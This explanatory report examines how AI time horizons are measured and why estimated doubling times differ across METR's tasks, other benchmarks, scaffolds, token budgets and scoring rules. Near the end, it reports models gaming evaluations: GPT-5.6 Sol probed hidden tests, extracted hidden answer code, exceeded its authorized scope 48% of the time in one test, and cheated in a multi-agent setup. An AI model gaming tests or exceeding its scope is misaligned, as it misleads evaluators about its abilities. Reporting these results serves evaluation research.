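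Witkin reports that baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus a bonus for succeeding and a larger one for being the fastest. The larger bonus was the hourly rate multiplied by the average time baseliners spent on the task. On a task that took eight hours on average, someone earning $75 an hour could gain $75 by working an hour longer or $600 by being the fastest. It's not obvious whether the incentive to work longer or the incentive to be fastest was stronger.

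METR accepts that its choices affect the horizons. It notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners, and that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the human times by about 25%. It considers consistency more important than any one of these choices. This is a good defence of the doubling time, but it does not show whether a particular model's horizon is three hours or six.

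Defenders of METR also pointed out that time horizons on other benchmarks show similar growth. Witkin replied on Transformer, the site that had published the essay, that those benchmarks share many of METR's flaws. Many of the human times in those benchmarks are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, and AI companies train their models intensively for all of the benchmarks.

Witkin is also concerned that models may have memorized the solutions to tasks whose solutions are public. To check, METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of TH1.1. Most changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came from the five RE-Bench problems, all public, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects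 the large effect a few tasks can have. With the public tasks removed and the SIMEX correction applied, Opus 4.6's horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes, at the bottom of METR's published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

### The success threshold

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure reliability. A model that succeeds at least half the time on nearly every task in a suite still has plenty of room to improve at the 80% or 95% threshold. The shape of the success curve determines how much shorter the horizon is at a higher threshold.

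The simplest proposal came from Toby Ord of the University of Oxford in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every second. A 16-hour task is then one eight-hour task after another, so an agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks completes a quarter of the 16-hour ones. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon h,

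chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Setting the chance to 0.8 gives t = h · log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For 99%, the factor is about 1/69.

The table compares this prediction with METR's early estimates for four models. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo. The 15-minute figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is METR's original, as quoted in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026).

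| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | about 15 minutes | 0.30 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Constant chance of failure | | | 0.32 |

Ord's rule works well for the leading model of early 2025 but badly for Opus 4.5, for which it predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Ord has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the rule is probably wrong. An agent's chance of failing per minute falls as it gets further into a task, so agents do better than the rule predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

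Ord changed position after Gus Hamilton's analysis, which used a Weibull curve, the standard next step up in complexity. The curve adds a parameter κ, making the chance of success 2^(−(t/h)^κ). Setting κ = 1 gives Ord's original rule, while a smaller κ means the chance of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. According to *The Half-Life Tax*, an online model of the cost of AI agents, Hamilton's analysis suggests a κ of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. For those models, the 80% horizon would then be 0.15 to 0.28 times the 50% horizon, which is still higher than the ratio for Opus 4.5.

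METR's curve fitting may account for much of the remaining gap. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and these failures flatten the fitted curve. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. As a test, METR changed Opus 4.6's results to show the model passing every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

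Giving all models the same slope avoids some of this instability. METR compared the alternatives by predicting results on task families left out of the fit, and the shared slope did best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope did better than separate slopes on nearly all their measures. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so both have the same doubling time. If the differences between slopes are mostly noise, much of the apparent stall in the 80% horizon between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 is noise too.

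There is also some disagreement about what an 80% horizon means. It could be the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or a task of that length picked at random. The second definition is the relevant one for an employer. It gives a shorter horizon, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. Moss found a roughly tenfold gap between the two and argued that METR reports the longer, more flattering one.

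METR's Thomas Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks, which makes its figure closer to the random-task version. For a model that was probably Opus 4.5, Kwa compared METR's figure of 42 minutes with Moss's figures of 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a random one. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician's likely explanation is that Moss included tasks whose human times are only estimates, so errors in the estimates looked like variation in difficulty. Moss withdrew the claim about which version METR computes and agreed that 80% horizons currently depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. Even a tenfold error in the horizons would change Moss's forecasts by only about a year, because it would affect the level of the trend and not its slope.

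Using a success threshold that varies with task length can change the estimated doubling time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's baseliners. By this measure the doubling time is 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. People, like models, fail more often on longer tasks, so the threshold falls as tasks get longer, and an improving model meets it at rapidly increasing lengths. But this measure depends entirely on the baseliners' failures, the part of the data that METR trusts least.

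TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total, too few to measure horizons at very high success thresholds. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

### The choice of curve and period

The regularization mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had made all the success curves slightly too flat. According to METR, this tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which exaggerated growth. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of growth at the recent pace.

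METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the success curve, including curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. For Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to this choice, the reasonable fits differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most lowered the 50% horizon, but the estimates generally stayed within the published interval. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these fitting choices, often a factor of two in either direction.

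The shape of the trend over time is less certain than the shape of the success curve. METR's original paper favoured an exponential, but Moss found that four curves fit the TH1.1 results, which start in 2023, about equally well. These were an exponential, two curves in which growth speeds up, and one that levels off. The exponential had a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), the same as METR's 131 days. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data provided no information about that date.

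Kwa objected that an exponential would probably fit the results back to 2019 better than the other curves, except perhaps one with slightly accelerating growth. Moss then added the older models and again found little difference in fit between the curves. However, the longer series had a visible kink, which a single smooth curve does not fit well.

Moss places the kink around the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in late 2024. In the first version of its paper, METR had found that the trend from 2023 to 2025 agreed with the trend since 2019 when it excluded the shortest tasks. By August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

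A sudden break and a gradual acceleration could both produce this pattern, but they lead to different forecasts. After a break, the doubling time would stay near its new value of about four months, whereas under gradual acceleration it would keep getting shorter. Moss thought a line with a break looked better by eye than a single straight line but did not test this impression. In Moss's forecasts, the steady exponential reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028, and the fastest-accelerating curve reaches it ten months earlier. The same two curves reach a 125-year horizon more than two and a half years apart.

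## Other benchmarks: how the choice of tasks changes the doubling time

Researchers have estimated doubling times on many tests besides METR's, covering programming, mathematics, science questions, office work and driving. Most estimates fall between two and six months, close to METR's own, but they range from about 70 days to about 20 months. Much of this spread comes from how researchers obtained the times humans take to do the tasks and which years they covered, and only part comes from differences in what AI can do.

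### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a standard test of programming ability. Its tasks are real problem reports from large open-source projects, such as Django (a framework for building websites) and Matplotlib (a library for drawing charts). An agent must change the project's code to fix the problem, and automatic tests check the fix. Passing these tests is easier than getting the fix accepted by the project's maintainers.

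Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons on this benchmark for six models released between late 2023 and the end of 2024. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on METR's tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon, METR's tasks | 50% horizon, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
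| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

Both columns cover the same models, so the difference must come from the tasks or the human completion times assigned to them. The two weakest models have horizons seven to eight times shorter on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's is slightly longer.

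Kwa and colleagues doubt the accuracy of the human times, which come from annotators who sorted the tasks into four groups: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. The geometric mean of each group's limits is 3.9 minutes for the easiest group and 120 minutes for the one-to-four-hour group. To check these times, METR had baseliners do six of the tasks. Four from the easiest group took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. Two from the one-to-four-hour group took between two and three hours, about as long as the annotators expected.

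An error of this kind makes the doubling time too short. These two groups are about five doublings apart by the annotators' times (3.9 to 120 minutes) but only two by the baseliners' times (33 to 132 minutes), so the same improvement in AI counts as more doublings when measured by the annotators' times. Lengthening the 70-day doubling time in that proportion gives about 170 days, more than enough to close the gap with METR's tasks. This correction is very rough because it relies on only six timed tasks, but it shows that errors in the human times could easily explain the whole difference.

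The annotators' estimates were low because they assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, whereas a baseliner starts with no knowledge of it. Half an hour of reading would turn a five-minute fix into a 35-minute task but make a two-hour fix only a quarter longer. Familiarity also mattered on METR's own code, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems.

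AI models may have had prior exposure to these projects too. Django and Matplotlib are public and popular, so their code and old problem reports are probably in most models' training data. If every model retained this material equally well, this would lengthen all the horizons without changing the doubling time. It would shorten the doubling time only if newer models retained more of the material, which Kwa and colleagues did not test.

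### Nine benchmarks, from mathematics to driving

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares nine existing benchmarks, mostly using scores published by others. Many of these scores are a single percentage for the whole benchmark, which isn't enough to determine both how capable a model is and how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. In those cases, METR assumed the average steepness from its own tasks and found the horizon that would produce the observed score. When METR tested this method on its own tasks, the horizons were within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25%.

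The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in programming, mathematics contests and science questions, and they were doubling every two to six months. The doubling time was about three months on Mock AIME, a set of problems modelled on an American school mathematics competition.

Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR describes computer use as about two years behind, which fits these figures, since a 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months each. Inaccurate clicking may explain much of the gap. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of 550 failures.

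Tesla's driver-assistance software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR did not find clearly slower-than-exponential growth in any domain, including robotics.

The human times behind these results are much rougher than those for METR's own tasks. METR's Thomas Kwa timed 28 questions from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, Kwa assumed about 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on memories of preparing for job interviews. For OSWorld and the robotics tasks, METR used the length of recorded demonstrations. For driving, it divided distance by an assumed speed.

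Errors in these guesses about how long problems take people could change the estimated doubling time a lot. Success falls much more steeply with human time on LiveCodeBench than on METR's tasks. The slopes would match if the hard problems took people 40 times as long as the easy ones, instead of the assumed five times. METR thinks this is unlikely. If it were true, easy and hard problems would be 5.3 doublings apart in human time instead of 2.3, and the estimated doubling time would be less than half as long.

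*BRIDGE* (2026) criticizes METR's comparison for relying on rules of thumb specific to each benchmark, and proposes predicting human times from AI models' results instead. This would avoid paying new baseliners, but it can work only where tasks that are harder for AI also take people longer.

The available benchmarks may also favour abilities that are improving quickly. METR notes that people may create benchmarks for abilities that are about to improve, and that benchmark tasks are usually easy to score, which makes it easier to train models on similar ones. Benchmarks mostly leave out the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

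### Project Euler

Project Euler is a website that publishes mathematical problems whose answers are single numbers. Solving one usually takes a mathematical insight and a computer program. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, used 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026. The site records how long after publication each registered user first submits the right answer. Holmes and Schmitt define a problem's human time as the geometric mean of the five fastest times.

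The longest 50% horizon rose from about 5 minutes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, to 4.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. A line through the seven models that set a new record on release gives a doubling time of about 75 days. The individual horizons are uncertain. GPT-5.4's 90% interval, for example, runs from 2.7 to 10.1 hours, and only three or four of the problems take humans longer than 4.3 hours.

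The horizons also depend heavily on which solvers are used to set the human time. GPT-5.4's horizon is 2.7 hours with only the fastest solver and 107 hours with the 50 fastest. Going from five solvers to 50 makes the typical problem's human time about eight times longer but GPT-5.4's horizon 25 times longer, so human times increase more for hard problems than for average ones. A broader comparison group would therefore probably make the doubling time even shorter. But Holmes and Schmitt use only the first five solvers because slower ones may have started days after a problem was published. Some of the fastest solvers may also have had help from AI, which would make the human times too short, especially for recent problems.

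### When human time barely predicts success

A time horizon is useful only if AI models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. For some kinds of work, this relationship is weak. On a benchmark of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated from this slow decline and calculated that the success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 17 hours. This doesn't show that the model would be reliable on 16-hour videos, and METR left video out of its main results.

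A weak link also distorts the doubling time. The 50% horizon is 2^(a/b), where a is the model's capability and b the steepness of its success curve. If better models raise a by g every month, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(g/b) every month, so

doubling time = b/g

The doubling time can therefore be short because models improve quickly (a large g) or because task length hardly matters (a small b).

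*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of 2.7 months for the best models, one of the shortest estimates anywhere. The researchers tested 41 language models on more than 12,000 short work assignments, based on a US government database of what each occupation involves. People with experience in the occupation rated the answers and estimated how long each assignment would take a person. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

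In the study by Mertens and colleagues, the time a task takes humans was a very weak predictor of whether a model would succeed. Making a task ten times as long reduced the log-odds of success by only 0.27, which lowers a 60% success rate by less than seven percentage points. For METR's data, they calculate a reduction of 1.08. Their own result is equivalent to a slope, b, of about 0.08 per doubling of task length. METR considers time horizons meaningless on a benchmark where most models have a b below 0.25.

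Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute assignments rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Over the same period, the length of assignment that models completed 60% of the time (the 60% horizon) grew about 47-fold, from 90 minutes to 70 hours, a doubling time of 2.7 months. The 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes. The same fitted curve puts the 50% horizon in August 2025 at about 1,300 hours, or eight working months, far longer than almost any assignment in the study.

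The doubling time can get shorter even when progress is slower. When Mertens and colleagues counted only answers better than an average worker's, the failure rate took longer to halve (3.2 to 4.5 years, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years for acceptable answers). But the doubling time fell to 1.6 months, because the success curve was flatter. If the curve had been as steep as in METR's data, the same monthly improvement would have given a doubling time of about 9.5 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

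The subject matter does not seem to explain the flat curve, since assignments from computing and mathematical occupations had nearly the same slope as the rest. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten it, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference, which they consider implausible. The format of the assignments may also have contributed, because each one supplied all the necessary information in about 150 words and limited the answer to 700. A worker who estimated 20 hours may have been estimating the whole job as done at work, including the time spent gathering that information.

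### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids these problems by not using human times at all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that

score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores together. Two models can be compared even if they were run on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

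To make the index easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts it into time horizons. They used about 60% of the models that METR had also measured and tested the formula on the others. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Most single benchmarks did worse, and SWE-bench Verified predicted METR's horizons less well than guessing the average. By this formula, capability was growing fast enough to double the horizon about every four months. Uncertainty in the growth rate alone gives a range of 3.4 to 5 months.

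Epoch AI also has a simpler rule that five index points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The rule should work equally well for the 50% and 80% horizons because their long-run doubling times were almost identical in METR's original paper (207 and 204 days).

The rule describes only an average over past models, and individual models can be far from it. The rule implies two and a half doublings for the gap of nearly 13 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but the horizon on METR's tasks rose from 18 minutes for the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 39 minutes for o1, just over one doubling. For the next seven points, from o1 to GPT-5, the rule implies one and a half doublings, and METR's original estimates show 1.8.

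A single number also hides differences between abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that uses images. If companies concentrate on programming, coding horizons could grow faster than estimates based on the index. The four-month figure is also not fully independent evidence for METR's trend, because the conversion was calibrated on METR's horizons.

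The index is more useful for comparing kinds of models. Epoch AI found that, since September 2024, the best reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, have gained 14 points a year, while other models have gained 6. By the five-point rule, these rates correspond to doubling times of about 4 and 10 months. Researchers who tested models in 2026 without letting them write out their reasoning found a similarly long doubling time of close to a year, ranging from 246 to 387 days depending on the category of question.

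### Where the differences come from

The table converts all the doubling times to days. The intervals are 95% intervals, and the ECI's covers only the uncertainty in the index's growth rate.

| Tasks | Source of human times | Models released | Doubling time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's TH1 | Mostly timed baseliners | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 |
| METR's TH1.1 | Mostly timed baseliners | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
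| SWE-bench Verified | Annotators' estimates | Late 2023 to 2024 | About 70 days | |
| Programming, mathematics and science benchmarks | Varied, many of them estimates | Up to mid-2025 | 60 to 180 days | |
| Computer use | Recorded demonstrations and attempts | Up to mid-2025 | Similar to the row above | |
| Tesla driver assistance | Distance at an assumed speed | Up to mid-2025 | About 610 days | |
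| Project Euler | Five fastest solvers | March 2025 to March 2026 | About 75 days | |
| Work assignments (Mertens and colleagues) | Workers' estimates | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | About 82 days | |
| Questions without written reasoning | | | 246 to 387 days, by category | |
| ECI, converted to horizons | None | Up to late 2025 | About 125 days | 102 to 152 |

Errors in the human times probably explain most of the gap in doubling time between SWE-bench Verified and METR's tasks, since the models and dates were the same and the baseliners' timings suggested an error of about the size needed to produce the gap. The short doubling time for the work assignments comes from the weak link between human time and success, so it isn't good evidence that AI improves faster at office work than at programming.

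The dates covered explain most of the gap between Project Euler's doubling time of 75 days and METR's long-run figure of 196 days. Project Euler covers a single year of rapid progress. Over almost the same year, from February 2025 to February 2026, METR's leading horizon grew from one hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6), doubling roughly every 100 days. The remaining gap of about 25 days could reflect faster progress in mathematics, the choice of human solvers, or chance.

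Real differences in ability are clearest when models can't write out their reasoning. Progress under that condition has been two to three times slower than on METR's recent tasks, which suggests that much of the recent growth in horizons depends on written reasoning. The driving result is harder to interpret because it covers only Tesla's product and uses data that drivers report themselves. METR believes that Waymo, a competitor, is probably far ahead of Tesla.

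Abilities differ much more in the length of their horizons than in their doubling times. This matters for software projects, which may require several abilities. Suppose a project includes testing a program by clicking through its screens, and the horizon for that work is 50 times shorter than the horizon for writing code. Even if both horizons double every four months, AI will reach any given horizon in testing almost two years after it does in coding. Similarly, METR says the date when AI research is automated is likely to depend on the last skills that AI acquires.

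## Tests of agent setup: scaffolding, budgets and scoring

The same model can get very different horizons on the same tasks, depending on its scaffold, its token budget and how evaluators score its attempts. In published tests, switching between well-made scaffolds usually changed results by the equivalent of about three months of progress or less. On cybersecurity tasks, larger token budgets had a much bigger effect than switching scaffolds and also made the trend steeper. The largest effect came from how evaluators scored cheating, which changed the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 11 hours to more than 270.

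### Shifting the trend or steepening it

Suppose last year's best model has a horizon of one hour and this year's has one of eight hours. That is three doublings in 12 months, or one every four months. If a new scaffold doubles both horizons, to two and 16 hours, the doubling time is still four months. The trend line shifts upwards, and AI reaches any given horizon four months earlier. As in the extrapolation formula, the gain in months is the doubling time × log₂(new horizon ÷ old horizon).

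Now suppose the new scaffold leaves last year's model at a horizon of one hour but raises this year's to 32 hours. The horizon then doubles five times in 12 months, so the trend is steeper, with a doubling time of 2.4 months. This can happen because newer models make better use of the same setup, or because developers improve their scaffolds every year and evaluators always use the latest one.

To tell a shift from a steeper trend, researchers have to test both old and new models with both setups.

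### What a better scaffold adds

METR mostly uses two scaffolds of its own: ReAct, a simple loop of single commands, and Triframe, which rates several candidate commands before each step. OpenAI's Codex is a loop like ReAct with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code can also start subagents, extra copies of the model that search the code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much longer instructions, including one to keep a to-do list, and each company has tuned its product for its own models.

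METR chooses among these scaffolds by trying them on its development set. Many people suspect that its own scaffolds hold models back, so in February 2026 it compared them with the commercial products on its main tasks (METR, 2026). It ran Claude Opus 4.5 with both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 with both Triframe and Codex, then resampled the results many times, as it does for its confidence intervals. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is practically a tie, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

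One likely reason is that Claude Code and Codex are mostly used by people who check in during the work. GPT-5 ended many of its Codex runs by offering further help, although no user was present. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 noticed only at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks small changes to the instructions could make these agents moderately better. It also thinks the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI specialized for Codex could plausibly do better there, but doubts that this would more than double the time horizon. At the latest doubling time, a doubling equals 3.6 months of progress.

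METR had found no major gains from these commercial scaffolds in earlier experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The models came out over about nine months in 2025, so there is no sign that the scaffolds steepened the trend in that period.

An independent comparison also found that the choice of scaffold affected success rates much less than token use. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) ran two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. With the model held fixed, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had a typical way of failing that was the same for both models. For example, agents in OpenCode tended to sit in idle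 loops until they ran out of time.

The slope of METR's success curves lets us convert the eight-point gap into months of progress. Going from 46% to 54% success raises the log-odds by 0.32. On METR's tasks, each doubling of task length lowered the log-odds by about 0.56 for GPT-5 and 0.40 for Opus 4.5. The gap is therefore equivalent to 0.6 to 0.8 of a doubling in task length, or two to three months of progress at the latest rate. The conversion is rough because Golev used different tasks and weaker models.

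### Larger token budgets

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured 80% horizons on cybersecurity tasks while varying the number of tokens an agent could use. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' horizon from roughly two hours to 14. That sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time AISI had earlier estimated with the smaller budget.

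For models released over the past year, horizons also grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. If the same ratio applied to AISI's earlier estimate, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to 2.9.

A fixed budget affects the longest tasks most. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a human would need, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own. Token use grew roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise much faster than the fitted relationship, which implies that a 40-hour task needs at most 40 times as many tokens as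 a one-hour task. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

On software tasks, the benefit of extra tokens levels off sooner. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on real software engineering problems (SWE-Bench Pro) and command-line tasks (TerminalBench). On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million tokens, the most that evaluators usually allow, to 30 million increased the success rate by 0.3 percentage points. On TerminalBench, raising it from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points. AISI reports that raising the limit from one million to ten million improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%, so smaller budgets do hold models back.

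In its scaffold comparison, METR gave Opus 4.5 eight million tokens per attempt. Raising the limit to 32 million in the Claude Code test barely changed the horizon. METR's trend through 2025 therefore probably doesn't have the problem that AISI found in its own trend. This may not hold for week-long tasks. If token use rises in proportion to human time, a 40-hour task needs five times as many tokens as an eight-hour one, and keeping the old limit would make progress appear to slow.

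### The cost of a successful attempt

An agent's failures also cost money. On Project Euler, Holmes and Schmitt found that the median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one. At a 50% success rate, there is one failure for every success, so each correct answer costs about 3.5 times as much as a single successful attempt. At an 80% success rate, it costs about 1.6 times as much. Checking which attempts succeeded adds to the cost.

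Even so, agents can be far cheaper than people on large, precisely specified jobs. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, and the new version must give exactly the same output. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At $150 an hour, even two weeks would cost $12,000. The model may have seen gotree's public code during training, although early checks suggested that memorization did not dominate the results.

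An agent's hourly price is a poor guide to the value of its work. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review by early users, advertises that model as an engineer available for less than $6 an hour. A 19-day MirrorCode run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600, also just under $6 an hour, but no model has fully rebuilt a program of that size. The successful gotree run cost $18 an hour.

Agents are less competitive on open-ended work. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people put in about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models each had up to $10,000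 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The human cost is very uncertain, because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model.

### Scoring rules and cheating

Evaluators must also decide how many answers an agent may submit. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 and counted an attempt as successful if any was correct. On SWE-Bench Pro, this raised the success rate by 14 percentage points compared with counting only the first submission, from about 53% to 68%. By the same conversion as before, this equals four to five months of progress, more than the largest gap between scaffolds in Golev's test. Most of the gain remained when the agents did not learn whether their answers were right.

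Cheating is a more difficult case. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with ReAct. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

METR's standard rule counts such runs as failures. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports Sol's horizon under three rules. The last column converts the differences into months, using a doubling time of 3.6 months.

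| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | Difference from the standard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | |
| Discard | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) | 9.5 months |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | More than 16 months |

The standard rule, which counts runs that exploit a loophole as failures, can underestimate a model that would have solved the task honestly if the loophole had not existed. Counting those runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them removed the results for several long tasks, and The Decoder notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

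If each generation of models cheated more than the last, METR's standard rule would make progress look slower than it is. But the rate of cheating does not always rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models exceed their authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. It reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that its successor never did. METR believes that a scaffold's instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

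### Teams of agents

Some scaffolds divide a job among several agents. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Sol scored 88.8% on its own and 91.9% in OpenAI's "ultra mode", which hands parts of the work to subagents. Ultra mode removed more than a quarter of the failures, but on METR's slopes the gain is again equivalent to only two to three months of progress. Part of it may come from the extra tokens the subagents use.

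A programmer's experiment shows how cheating can inflate such comparisons. In *Sol loves to cheat*, jumploops (2026) describes a supervisor agent that asks worker agents for a design document, then a detailed specification, and then the code. The system reached 94% on the same benchmark, but jumploops then found that Sol had started to cheat.

Teams of agents should help most with jobs that divide into separately checkable parts. By early 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, though the results were imperfect. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes a later example, the Craft suite of open-source alternatives to commercial software. Its developers used coding agents to produce 12 application repositories in 12 days of public work. These are early versions, and nobody has verified that they are complete or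 reliable. Malo and colleagues point out that the full cost of replacing a product also includes checking the new software, moving to it, hosting it, maintaining it and dealing with its failures. Making code cheaper to write does not necessarily reduce these other costs.

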